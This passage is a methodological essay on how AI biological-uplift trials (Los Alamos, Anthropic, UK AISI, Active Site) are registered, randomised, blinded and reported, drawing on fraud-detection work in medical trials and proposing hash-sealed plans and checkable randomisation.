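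A dated allocation list would have let readers check the size of the trial. Dugan and Lahart compared two drafts and found 421 teams in the April 2024 version but 221 in the September one. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a typing error or a narrower definition of who counted as a materials scientist. But if the firm had deposited a list of coded team numbers and their waves in May 2022, the author would have had to account for the 200 missing teams. Such a list need not reveal trade secrets, and researchers can even make the random draw publicly checkable.

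**Data custody** means who holds the records between their collection and their analysis. Toner-Rodgers was the only author, so no co-author could have received the files independently. A rule could have required the firm to send its records directly to a data office at MIT, which would then have passed them on to him. This safeguard would have worked whether or not the experiment took place. If it did not, no records would have arrived. If the firm took part and then changed its mind, as he claims, the office would have heard about it. Economists at MIT have since discussed examining the raw data behind students' papers.

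**Access to participant-level data** would have allowed the most thorough check. Toner-Rodgers said he had 1.6 million entries from scientists' activity logs, along with test results for compounds and links to patent filings. Anyone who invented such records would have to make them consistent with one another and with patent applications that eventually become public. Readers got only summaries, some of them inconsistent. In his table on the quality of materials, one estimate of 0.066 has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.032. This implies a p-value of about 0.04, but the table marks it as significant at the 1% level. Another estimate is 11 standard errors from zero but is marked as significant only at the 5% level. Honest drafts also contain such errors, and an outsider needs the underlying data to distinguish mistakes from fabrication. Under CONSORT 2025, trial reports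 should state how others can obtain such data.

### Registering an invented trial

Registration usually doesn't include most of these safeguards. Registry staff who check entries don't inspect laboratories. Someone who planned to invent a trial could register it, wait a plausible length of time and then make up data to fit the plan. The result might look better than an honest trial, because no invented participant has to drop out and no outcome has to change. Registration does make it harder to invent a trial that has supposedly already happened, since nobody can backdate the entry.

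A registered plan guards against selective analysis, but to detect fabrication, someone has to compare the report with the site, the participants or the original records. In *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, Ioannidis (2024) lists reforms that include registration and data sharing, and writes that none of the reforms requires assuming that science has a problem with fraud. There was also little reason for selective analysis in the materials paper. Its three main effects all had p-values of about 0.001 or less, so the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test would not have mattered.

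Ioannidis adds that the work of John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, made him think again about fraud. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also obtained spreadsheets of individual patient data. He looked for copied blocks, repeated sequences, impossible values and wrong calculations, and classed any of these as false data. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough for a journal to retract it.

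| When submitted | Spreadsheet | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | No | 298 | 4 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
| Before March 2019 | Yes | 16 | 8 (50%) | 5 (31%) |
| From March 2019 | No | 75 | 2 (3%) | 0 |
| From March 2019 | Yes | 137 | 59 (43%) | 35 (26%) |
| Whole period | No | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Whole period | Yes | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

The contrast between 44% and 2% overstates how much the spreadsheets contributed, because Carlisle did not choose the trials at random. At first he requested data only when he was already suspicious. From 2019 the journal routinely requested data from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most papers, including China, Egypt and India. Carlisle made every judgement himself, and he says that the zombie label is his opinion.

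But selection can't explain the whole difference. For every trial, Carlisle also calculated how likely the published averages for age, height and similar traits would be if researchers had assigned participants at random. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, 61 (84%) gave a p-value above 0.01, so screening the summary tables at that threshold would have missed them. In most cases he found the problem only in the individual rows.

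Carlisle's figures for zombie trials include trials that he thought incompetence had ruined, so they are not rates of fraud, although others have used them that way. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*, for example, describes the 26% as entirely fabricated studies. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that such checks can show that something is wrong with the data, but only an investigation can establish why.

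Registration played a minor part in this work. Inconsistencies in a registered protocol were one reason Carlisle might ask for a spreadsheet, so at least some of the suspect trials had a public record. He wants the organisations that register, fund and approve trials to take on a regulatory role.

Even with the spreadsheets, an editor can miss false data. Carlisle had edited one trial through five revisions before the journal published it in March 2019. He requested the data that month and found copied segments among the 536 rows when he sorted them by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that file. In another trial, he didn't notice repeated sequences of numbers until the fourth revision. The authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data.

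Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, also found that identifying problematic trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* often depended on individual patient data. The problematic trials were all single-centre and tended to have fewer authors, but he could not otherwise reliably distinguish them from the rest. He adds that individual patient data are often unavailable after publication. Where a trial of AI has no journal editor to request its individual-level data before publication, the funder, the host institution or an outside auditor has to do so.

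## Small laboratory studies and partly published trials by developers and institutes

Much of the evidence on uplift is not published in journals. In 2025, scientists at a US national laboratory posted a preprint about a ten-person experiment, the AI developer Anthropic summarised trials in the documents it issues with new models, and a British government institute described a trial in one sentence of a survey of trends. The ten-person experiment is by far the easiest of these to check. Its task was harmless, so the researchers could publish what every participant did.

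### Ten employees at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1, a model that reasons in steps before answering. All ten were asked to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin.

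The work took three days, and participants passed or failed each day, mainly according to whether their bacteria had grown overnight. Anyone who failed could try a second time. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, then tested the finished samples for proinsulin. On the first attempt, three of the five ChatGPT users and one of the five people in the internet arm passed all three days. Five of the six failures happened on the second day.

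The size of the advantage depends on the definition of success:

| Definition of success | ChatGPT arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Proinsulin confirmed, first attempt only | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Proinsulin confirmed, either attempt | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

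Romero-Severson and colleagues define success in their methods as detection of proinsulin, but they report completion of the three days first in their results. They mention no registration or analysis plan, so readers can't tell which outcome they would have named as primary. The choice makes little difference to the conclusion here because none of the measured differences is distinguishable from chance, but it could decide the result of a larger trial.

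Because the individual results are public, readers can also find small discrepancies. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person in the internet arm succeeded on the second attempt, but the individual results show two, which matches their total of three. Two people in the internet arm began their second attempt on day two, while everyone else who tried again started from day one. One of those two succeeded, and that one person makes up a fifth of the arm.

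Staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt. This let the researchers see how participants handled later stages, but it makes the success rates hard to interpret, as Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge. Staff who know which arm a participant is in may unintentionally give more or less help. A protocol could have specified when staff should step in and what they could say.

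Los Alamos National Laboratory funded the study. OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT, and the researchers thank two of its employees for technical help, including Tejal Patwardhan, who had worked on OpenAI's 2024 trial. A Los Alamos news item says AI guided non-experts to "produce and purify insulin". But half the participants had no AI, and the paper describes proinsulin, not insulin, and doesn't describe participants purifying it.

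### What a pilot can show

Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot, meant to find out whether and how researchers could measure uplift in a real laboratory. They concluded that measurement was possible and that their results were consistent with uplift, though the results are just as consistent with no uplift. A one-sided Fisher's exact test on the first attempts gives a p-value of 0.26. With five people per arm, a two-sided test reaches significance only if the arms differ by at least four successes.

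The pilot was more informative about how people used the model. In early sessions, volunteers worked with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. They found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave*, a 2026 commentary by a writer at the University of Virginia, treats such failures as more important than the success rates. That emphasis seems right for a study of ten people. The commentary also argues for larger studies that keep the laboratory component.

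Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" in general, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather have a detailed record of the mistakes people make at each stage, and want observers' accounts of how people use the AI to count as much as the quantitative results.

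Differences between people are a good reason to test more of them and to assign them to groups at random. Detailed records give researchers more results to choose from. A study that counts five kinds of mistake at each of three stages has 15 comparisons, in addition to any measure of success. Researchers can also register descriptive studies by specifying in advance what observers will record and how they will classify it.

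Their rule for sample size has a similar problem. They suggest that the number of people in the AI arm should be roughly the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the arm needs 100 people, which they say is enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing even one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 people. One success also wouldn't show that AI was the cause unless a comparison group had failed.

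Their advice on choosing tasks is more persuasive. They recommend safe tasks that few people in the comparison group can finish. The tasks should also resemble the work that worries the researchers, divide into stages that people can attempt separately, and have outcomes that don't depend on an observer's opinion. They say the proinsulin task was too easy because people without AI could mostly complete it, and they suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing reagents or mislabelled samples. These obstacles would leave more room for an AI to help, but the estimated uplift would then depend partly on which obstacles the team chose, so the team should register them before the trial.

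### What ten people per arm can settle

Suppose the Los Alamos team had tested twice as many people and obtained the same success rates on the first attempt, six of ten with ChatGPT and two of ten without. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. The textbook formula for the difference gives:

0.60 − 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 10 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 10) = 0.40 ± 0.39

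By this formula, ChatGPT raises the success rate by between 1 and 79 percentage points, but the formula is unreliable in samples this small. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable here, gives a range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 67. So although the success rate tripled with ChatGPT, the result is consistent both with no benefit and with ChatGPT enabling two thirds of beginners to do something they otherwise couldn't. The first range just excludes zero and the second just includes it, so the statistical analysis plan should specify which method to use.

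A null result would be just as inconclusive. If five people in each arm had succeeded, Newcombe's interval for the difference would run from −37 to +37 percentage points, so a developer could not reasonably cite the trial as evidence that its model does not help beginners.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude. Anthropic published the results in a system card, a report on testing that a developer issues with a new model.

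The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), an entry in an index of AI companies' safety practices, gives the best short account of the design. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside recruiters, and each group had 8 to 10 people. The version of Claude they used had its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, presumably because it was counting only recent work.

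Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than the internet-only group. A developer hoping to show that its model was harmless would not have wanted that result. Scores also carry more information than pass/fail counts. But with ten people per group, a two-sided test reaches significance only if the gap is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or about 1.1 with eight per group.

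Space is another constraint. Anthropic gave the trial about two pages in the card for the Claude 4 models. In a later card, for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it gave about two pages to an uplift trial on virology protocols and less than a page to another on a catastrophic scenario. The 30 items of CONSORT 2025 would be hard to cover in that space, even in outline.

According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for those using its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Readers can't judge this difference without knowing whether Anthropic randomly assigned people to the two models at the same time or compared a new group with an earlier one. A later group may include better biologists or have clearer instructions.

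If a company runs a trial for each new model and publishes only some of them, the published trials may not be representative, however carefully each was run. A public registry entry for every trial would show how many were run, even if the entries contained little else. There is no sign that Anthropic has suppressed any trials.

The trials described above from Anthropic's system cards all concern written work, but the company has also run a small hands-on pilot in a wet lab. Hong and colleagues group this pilot with the Los Alamos study among earlier laboratory work that was either very small (ten people or fewer) or short.

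Small samples give imprecise measurements, which are tolerable when a model is far below a threshold but much less so when it is close. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### The UK institute's studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI for the British government. On 18 December 2025, the government published the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* to accompany AISI's first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Most of the report covers tests of AI models without human participants, but it also contains two findings about people.

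In one study by the institute, non-experts wrote experimental protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute doesn't report the number of participants, the success rate in either group, the confidence level, or whether it assigned people at random.

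The odds ratio of 4.7 is easy to misread without the success rates. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 means that 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% of the internet group succeeded, it means 82%, or 1.6 times as many. The news site Transformer nonetheless reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". Its article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also gave the impression that the institute had tested this ability in a wet lab, when the institute had checked a selection of protocols there to validate its scoring of AI-written ones.

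If the interval is a 95% interval and each person wrote one protocol, its width implies a sample of at least about 260 people in two equal groups. That would make the trial much larger than any of those by OpenAI, RAND or Anthropic. But if each person wrote several protocols, the number of people could be far smaller, and the analysis would have to allow for similarities between protocols written by the same person. Trial reports should state how many people took part and how many protocols each person wrote.

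The institute also reports that, in its own unpublished research, beginners who had an LLM were able to complete difficult laboratory work, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and no comparison with people who had only the internet. The link between heavier use and success does not show that the model helped, because more motivated people may ask more questions, and people whose experiments are going well have more steps to ask about. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier users did no better.

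In the same report, the institute said it aimed to release more of its results on laboratory work, but no full paper on either study seems to have followed. The institute has been more open about cyberattacks, which are also a sensitive subject. It commissioned a randomised trial of AI assistance with them, and RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gives the trial's design, dates (September 2025 to January 2026) and number of participants (157).

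The table below compares the three main studies. Its column on Anthropic covers the company's online account and the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| | Los Alamos pilot | Anthropic's 2025 planning trial | UK institute's protocol study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None mentioned; ethics approval before enrolment | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Sample size | 5 per arm | 8 to 10 per group | Not given |
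| Randomisation | Yes, method not described | Controlled trial; assignment not described | Not stated |
| Outcome | Three pass-or-fail days, then mass spectrometry | Score for a written plan | Feasibility of a written protocol |
| Uncertainty | No interval or test | Not given | Interval of 2.8 to 7.9, level not stated |
| Dropouts | None apparent; results shown for all ten | Not given | Not given |

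### STREAM and the EU Code

In August 2025 researchers from several AI policy and biosecurity organisations published *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reports like these. STREAM, "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", has 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models on chemistry and biology. A developer gets one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting it in part. As with CONSORT, a high score means good reporting and not necessarily a good test.

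In any report of a human trial, developers should state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. They should also state what evidence would disprove their conclusions and whether they pre-registered it. If experts graded the answers, the report should say who they were, whether they were blinded and how closely they agreed. It should also say how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release.

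But STREAM's first version is for benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a model answers by itself. McCaslin and colleagues leave out human uplift studies, apart from some preliminary guidance in an appendix, and warn that meeting the 28 criteria would not be enough for such a study. None of the criteria covers random assignment, dropouts or the choice of a primary outcome. For now, CONSORT 2025 is the better guide to a trial's design, and STREAM is useful for describing the model, its safeguards and the grading.

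They had Anthropic's work in mind as an example. They write that trials like the one in the Claude 4 card can be valuable, but are less so if outsiders can't examine the methods.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Its rules on safety testing apply only to the most capable models, those that could pose large-scale risks. Developers who sign the Code commit to state-of-the-art evaluations. It lists human uplift studies as one example method, but doesn't require developers to run them or enter them in a public registry. Developers report their findings to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

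Outside scientists are often the ones who notice mistakes, as Marcus did with OpenAI's correction for multiple tests. But unlike a regulator with the full report, they can't ask for the missing details.

### How much has to stay secret

Some details of these trials could help an attacker. A task description might identify a difficult step in making a weapon, and a grading rubric might show how to get past it. Even a result alone can be hazardous if it shows which model is most useful and for what. The UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason.

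Sample sizes, dropouts and the method of random assignment are of almost no use to an attacker. A team could announce that it would assign 150 people to two arms, judge success on "task C" by a pass-or-fail test and count anyone who left as a failure, without revealing what task C was. The risk of misuse justifies withholding the identity of the virus in the UK institute's study, but not the number of participants. McCaslin and colleagues use an invented test question to show how much can be redacted. They black out the pathogen and the method but leave the kind of answer required, the approximate length of each deleted part and the question's difficulty relative to the others.

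A public plan that withholds a few details would therefore solve most of the problem. Researchers would still need a way to prove that they fixed the secret part in advance and that it was sound.

One option is to register the trial under embargo, which suits commercial secrets and unreleased models better than dangerous biology. OSF's four-year embargo would protect a trial while it is running and stop participants from reading the hypotheses. But a method that could help someone make a weapon may still be dangerous in four years. The plan would also be stored on a server run for ordinary research, and a leak could not be undone.

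### Sealing a plan with a fingerprint

A team can instead keep the secret part of its plan in a file on its own computers and publish only the file's hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from it. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to create another file that matches it. The team posts the string in a dated registry before enrolling anyone. After the trial, a reviewer runs the same program on the file and checks that the result matches the posted string.

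This would have helped in a case like OpenAI's, where the dispute was about which tests the team had planned. The UK institute could use it without revealing anything about viruses, and it is almost free. But it has several weaknesses that a team needs to deal with beforehand.

If a file is predictable, an outsider can guess its contents and check the guess against its fingerprint. If the only secret in the plan for the yeast trial were which of the five tasks was the primary outcome, an outsider could write out all five versions, run each one through the program and see which string matched. Adding a long random password to the file prevents this, but the team must keep the password for the reviewer.

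A dishonest team could also post fingerprints of many plans and later reveal only the one that suits its results. Five possible primary outcomes, each with a one-sided or two-sided test, make ten plans. Private AsPredicted entries have the same loophole. The remedy is one numbered public entry for each trial, listing the arms, the sample size and a single fingerprint. Readers would then have reason to question a second entry for the same trial.

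The team must keep the exact file, because saving it again in a newer program may change its fingerprint. If the team splits the plan into parts and publishes a fingerprint of each one, it can make the statistical section public while keeping the biology sealed.

A file's digital fingerprint proves only that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. The file might still be vague or the trial badly designed, so the fingerprint is useful only if someone outside the team reads the file.

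### Reviewers with full access

McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer can leave out a sensitive detail and keep its credit under STREAM if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with specific outside organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

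The value of the statement depends on what the reviewer checked. Confirming that an institute "received further information" gives readers little assurance. For a trial, the reviewer should confirm that the sealed plan matches its fingerprint, that the report uses the planned primary outcome and tests, and that it accounts for every participant. Carlisle found most of the false data in medical trials only when he had spreadsheets of individual records, which suggests that reviewers should get these records too.

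A reviewer's independence is harder to arrange than its access. Deloitte graded the plans so that Anthropic's staff didn't have to, but grading is not a review of the design or the analysis. A government institute can review a company's trial, but the institute's own trials need a different reviewer, perhaps an institute in another country. Few people know enough about both dangerous biology and clinical statistics, and many of them already work for the organisations they would be reviewing. A reviewer should at least publish its name, who paid it and whether it could object in public.

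### Harmless substitute tasks

The other approach is to choose a task that is safe to describe, which avoids most of the secrecy. The proinsulin task let Romero-Severson and colleagues publish their materials, their scoring and each person's results, and any university with a teaching laboratory could repeat the study. Substitute tasks also protect participants from learning anything dangerous.

Using harmless substitutes makes a trial less relevant to dangerous work. Success with harmless bacteria is evidence about a dangerous procedure only to the extent that both require the same skills, and the people best placed to judge this may be unable to explain their reasons publicly. An assistant might also answer every question about insulin but refuse questions about a pathogen. In that case, the trial measures what the model could contribute without its safeguards rather than what the released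 product would do.

Still, substituting a harmless task for the dangerous one has the strongest case of these remedies for laboratory trials. It leaves one debatable assumption, that the two tasks are sufficiently alike, which a small group of cleared experts can assess once. With a secret task, outsiders have to take the procedure, the scoring and often the result on trust each time. Substitution also leaves much less for fingerprints and reviewers to cover, mainly the reasoning that links the two tasks. The 153-person Active Site trial used substitute tasks and an advisory board.

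## How the Active Site trial was designed and registered

Active Site, a US research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, built its trial from harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 beginners worked on these tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. The 76 people in the Internet arm could use only the web, while the 77 in the LLM arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

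In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's authors explains why it was run. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

### Five tasks and one primary outcome

Hong and colleagues recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media and community events. They accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so the results may not apply to people without any scientific education.

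| Task | Skill tested | What counted as success | Part of the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | Error and variation of at most 5% across 15 diluted samples | No |
| Cell culture | Keeping human cells alive and uncontaminated | Three successive rounds of growth with enough living cells each time | Yes |
| Molecular cloning | Assembling pieces of DNA | Two finished molecules that match the target sequences | Yes |
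| Virus production | Making a harmless virus in human cells | Enough copies of the virus's genome | Yes |
| RNA quantification | Measuring the amount of a given RNA in a sample | A valid calibration and an answer within a factor of two of the true value | No |

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had to start with micropipetting, and only those who succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Each task had a milestone, an easier standard that marked partial success.

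The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site chose this outcome because someone who fails at any one of the tasks could not construct a virus from start to finish. Each participant either passes or fails, and the main conclusion rests on one comparison instead of the 50 in OpenAI's 2024 trial. However, few beginners may pass all three tasks. If half the participants succeeded at each task and the results were independent, only one in eight would pass.

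A participant who passed all three tasks would still not have made a virus from scratch. Staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants did not have to use the molecules they had assembled. They also did not have to buy materials or equip a laboratory. Active Site kept the tasks biologically unconnected for safety, much as Gryphon's specialists gave each of OpenAI's written tasks a different agent. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial therefore measured separate skills, not the ability to carry out a whole project.

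### What the first registration fixed

Active Site registered the trial on AsPredicted, as number 235922, before participant activities began. It registered the statistical analysis plan separately, after the trial had started. Hong and colleagues describe the first entry only at scattered points in their paper. By their account, the team used it to fix:

- the primary outcome
- the milestone for each task, as a measure of partial success
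- a one-sided test of whether the LLM arm did better, using a method that the later analysis plan replaced
- the times that would determine the random assignment

The AsPredicted form also includes questions about exclusions and sample size, so the entry presumably gives both. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the entry covered the success rates on individual tasks, the treatment of dropouts or the rules for adding new models.

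A one-sided test suits a security trial, where the worry is that a model helps too much. It would be a poor choice for a university deciding whether to give its students chatbots, because the university would also need to know about any harm.

The team put further detail in an appendix on its own website, where it could replace the file at any time, which AsPredicted doesn't allow. Including the appendix's hash in the AsPredicted entry would have let readers check whether the file had changed, but Hong and colleagues don't mention one.

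"Before participant activities" is also slightly vague, because it could refer to the safety and LLM training or to the first laboratory session that followed. Either way, the team registered the primary outcome before anyone had attempted a task. The first question in the *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* is whether the researchers have already collected any data, and a note discourages them from answering yes. The medical journal editors' rule is stricter, since it requires registration before the first participant enrols.

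There is independent evidence that the primary outcome was set before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that Active Site contacted their organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, in August 2025, during the trial. Before the results were known, the institute asked 77 forecasters to predict what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks, so the forecasters could have noticed if the team had later switched to a more favourable outcome.

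The trial was also much easier to trace than the materials study that MIT disavowed. Hong and colleagues name the city, the dates, the ethics board and its approval number, the suppliers and more than 50 people who helped, so anyone who doubted that the trial took place could ask many of those involved. In its directory entry *Panoplia Laboratories*, the medical technology consortium MTEC lists a "Research Protocol Technician Study" of whether LLMs can help people with minimal laboratory experience.

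### Random assignment that outsiders can check

Active Site had its full list of participants before the laboratory work began and assigned all 153 in one batch, whereas many medical trials assign patients one by one as they arrive. Heaton (2019), in *ROBERT*, a blog post about proving that a trial was random, calls this kind of arrangement "a wonderful opportunity for shenanigans". A researcher with a complete list can run the draw repeatedly and keep the version that looks most promising.

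The usual defence is a table comparing the arms on age, education and similar traits, but it's weak. Suppose a team had a test score for every participant, ran the draw 20 times and kept the result that gave the LLM arm the highest average score. With arms of 76 and 77 people, the LLM arm would start about 0.30 standard deviations ahead on average, and a conventional test at the 5% level would miss the imbalance about 60% of the time.

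Hong and colleagues used a procedure that leaves a public trail:

1. In the first AsPredicted entry, the team registered the times at which it would take random numbers from a public source.
2. The team divided participants by their preferred session, morning or afternoon, so that each arm would have enough space and workstations in each session. Statisticians call such groups strata.
3. At the registered times, the Randomness Beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published new random numbers.
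4. An independent statistician entered these numbers as seeds in a computer program, which assigned participants within each stratum to the two arms with equal probability. A seed is the starting point for a random-looking sequence, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.
5. The statistician loaded the assignments directly into the trial's database, which hid them from study staff.

The beacon's numbers are hard to predict or alter. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a beacon of this design combines at least two separate random number generators to publish a new string of 512 random bits at regular intervals, such as once a minute. NIST signs and time-stamps each string, keeps the old ones public, and links them in a chain of hashes that would break if an old string were changed. NIST suggests using such beacons to choose the groups in clinical trials, among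 other uses.

To check the assignment, an outsider would look up the registered times, download the strings NIST published at those times, and run the team's public program on the same list of participants. If the output did not match the arms in which people worked, someone must have changed the assignment or the inputs. The outsider would need the list of participants, with each person's code, session and arm. Hong and colleagues don't mention publishing one, although a list of random codes would not identify anyone.

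The list also has to be final before the registered time. If the program assigns people by their position on the list, a team that reordered the list after seeing the random string could put anyone in either arm. Hong and colleagues don't say when they fixed the order. A team could also register 20 private AsPredicted entries with different times and later reveal only the one with the best draw. Posting a hash of the list in a registry that doesn't allow private entries would prevent both kinds of manipulation.

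Checkable randomness can also undermine blinding. Once NIST has published the random string, anyone with the registered times, the program and the ordered list can calculate who is in which arm. Active Site's investigators had at least the times. If they also had the program and the list, they could have worked out the assignments even if these were hidden in the database. The simplest remedy is for the independent statistician to shuffle the list, post its hash and keep the order secret until unblinding.

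Anyone who tries to repeat the draw needs to know whether the sizes of the arms were fixed in advance. Hong and colleagues call their method "stratified simple randomization". J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in trials of anti-poverty programmes, compares simple randomisation to drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back each time, so the sizes of the arms vary by chance. Leaving the balls out of the urn fixes the sizes. With 153 separate coin tosses, a split as even as 76 to 77 happens only about 13% of the time, so the program may have fixed the sizes, which would also have made it easier to plan the workstations. Either method is fair, and the published code should show which one the statistician used.

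Hong and colleagues report that the arms were well balanced, but they collected the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had worked in their arms for several days. The timing makes little difference to data on age or education, but it could affect answers about confidence or the usefulness of LLMs, since people in the LLM arm had just spent up to 16 hours using them. Only 127 people took the reasoning test, which was given at the end of the trial. Successfully recalculating the assignments from the beacon would therefore be better evidence that they were made honestly than the baseline tables are.

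### Who knew which arm people were in

Participants knew which arm they were in because they could tell whether they were using a chatbot. According to Hong and colleagues, the investigators, the data analysts and all study staff except two coordinators did not know the assignments. The independent statistician who made the assignments could also have known them.

Each participant had a pseudonym for everyday use, such as "Wise Wolf", and a secret code, such as WZQZ, which they used only to submit samples. A scientist might have known that Wise Wolf used a chatbot, but could not tell which cells were Wise Wolf's.

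The two coordinators who knew the assignments collected and delivered the samples. The team then mixed samples from both arms and assessed them in batches, because an assessor might otherwise have guessed the arm from when a sample arrived. Most of the scoring came from instruments, such as an automated cell counter, and an outside company sequenced the DNA. An assessor who guessed the arm would therefore have had much less room to favour it than someone grading a written plan.

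For cloning and RNA quantification, participants submitted their own analyses, and staff checked them. A file name or a phrase copied from a chatbot could reveal which arm a participant was in, and Hong and colleagues don't say whether anyone removed such clues. The scoring rules were numerical, though, which limits how much a clue could affect the scores.

Participants knew which arm they were in, which is harder to deal with. People in the Internet arm had volunteered for a study of AI and might have tried less hard when they learned they would not get any. Hourly pay and the completion bonus gave them a reason to stay, and 64 people in each arm attended enough sessions to qualify for the per-protocol set. Disappointment therefore didn't cause many more people to drop out of one arm, though it could still have reduced effort. The closest thing to a placebo would have been an older, weaker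 chatbot, but the trial would then have compared two models instead of measuring the effect of having one.

The arms worked in separate spaces, which made it harder for people in the LLM arm to pass on a chatbot's advice but also meant that local accidents could affect one arm more than the other. If a contaminated incubator ruined the cells in one space, the damage would look like an effect of the LLM. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the accident happens afterwards. The arms could have swapped spaces between the morning and afternoon sessions, or halfway through the trial, to even out such differences. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the arms swapped, or which equipment they shared.

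Separate spaces also make it hard to keep staff blinded. Active Site says that trained safety officers continuously oversaw the participants. An officer watching participants type questions to ChatGPT would soon know which arm they were in, yet Hong and colleagues count only two unblinded coordinators among the staff. Perhaps the officers were not part of the study staff, or the coordinators did both jobs. Staff were not supposed to give technical instruction, unlike at Los Alamos, where they helped people who got stuck. But a beginner can learn something even from a nod or a worried look, so it would help to know which staff were in the room.

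The couriers took no part in the design, scoring or analysis, but they handled the samples and knew which arm each participant was in. Living cells can die before delivery, so consistently longer delays for one arm could have lowered its scores. There is no evidence that this happened. A log of collection and delivery times would let a reviewer compare delays between arms. A hatch where participants left samples marked only with their codes would have removed most of the need for unblinded couriers.

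### Keeping chatbots out of the Internet arm

All participants took the same four-hour course on using LLMs before random assignment. It covered writing prompts, using images and documents, and dealing with false answers, and it used general examples rather than ones from the study's tasks. If the course had been only for the LLM arm, nobody could have separated its effect from that of the chatbots.

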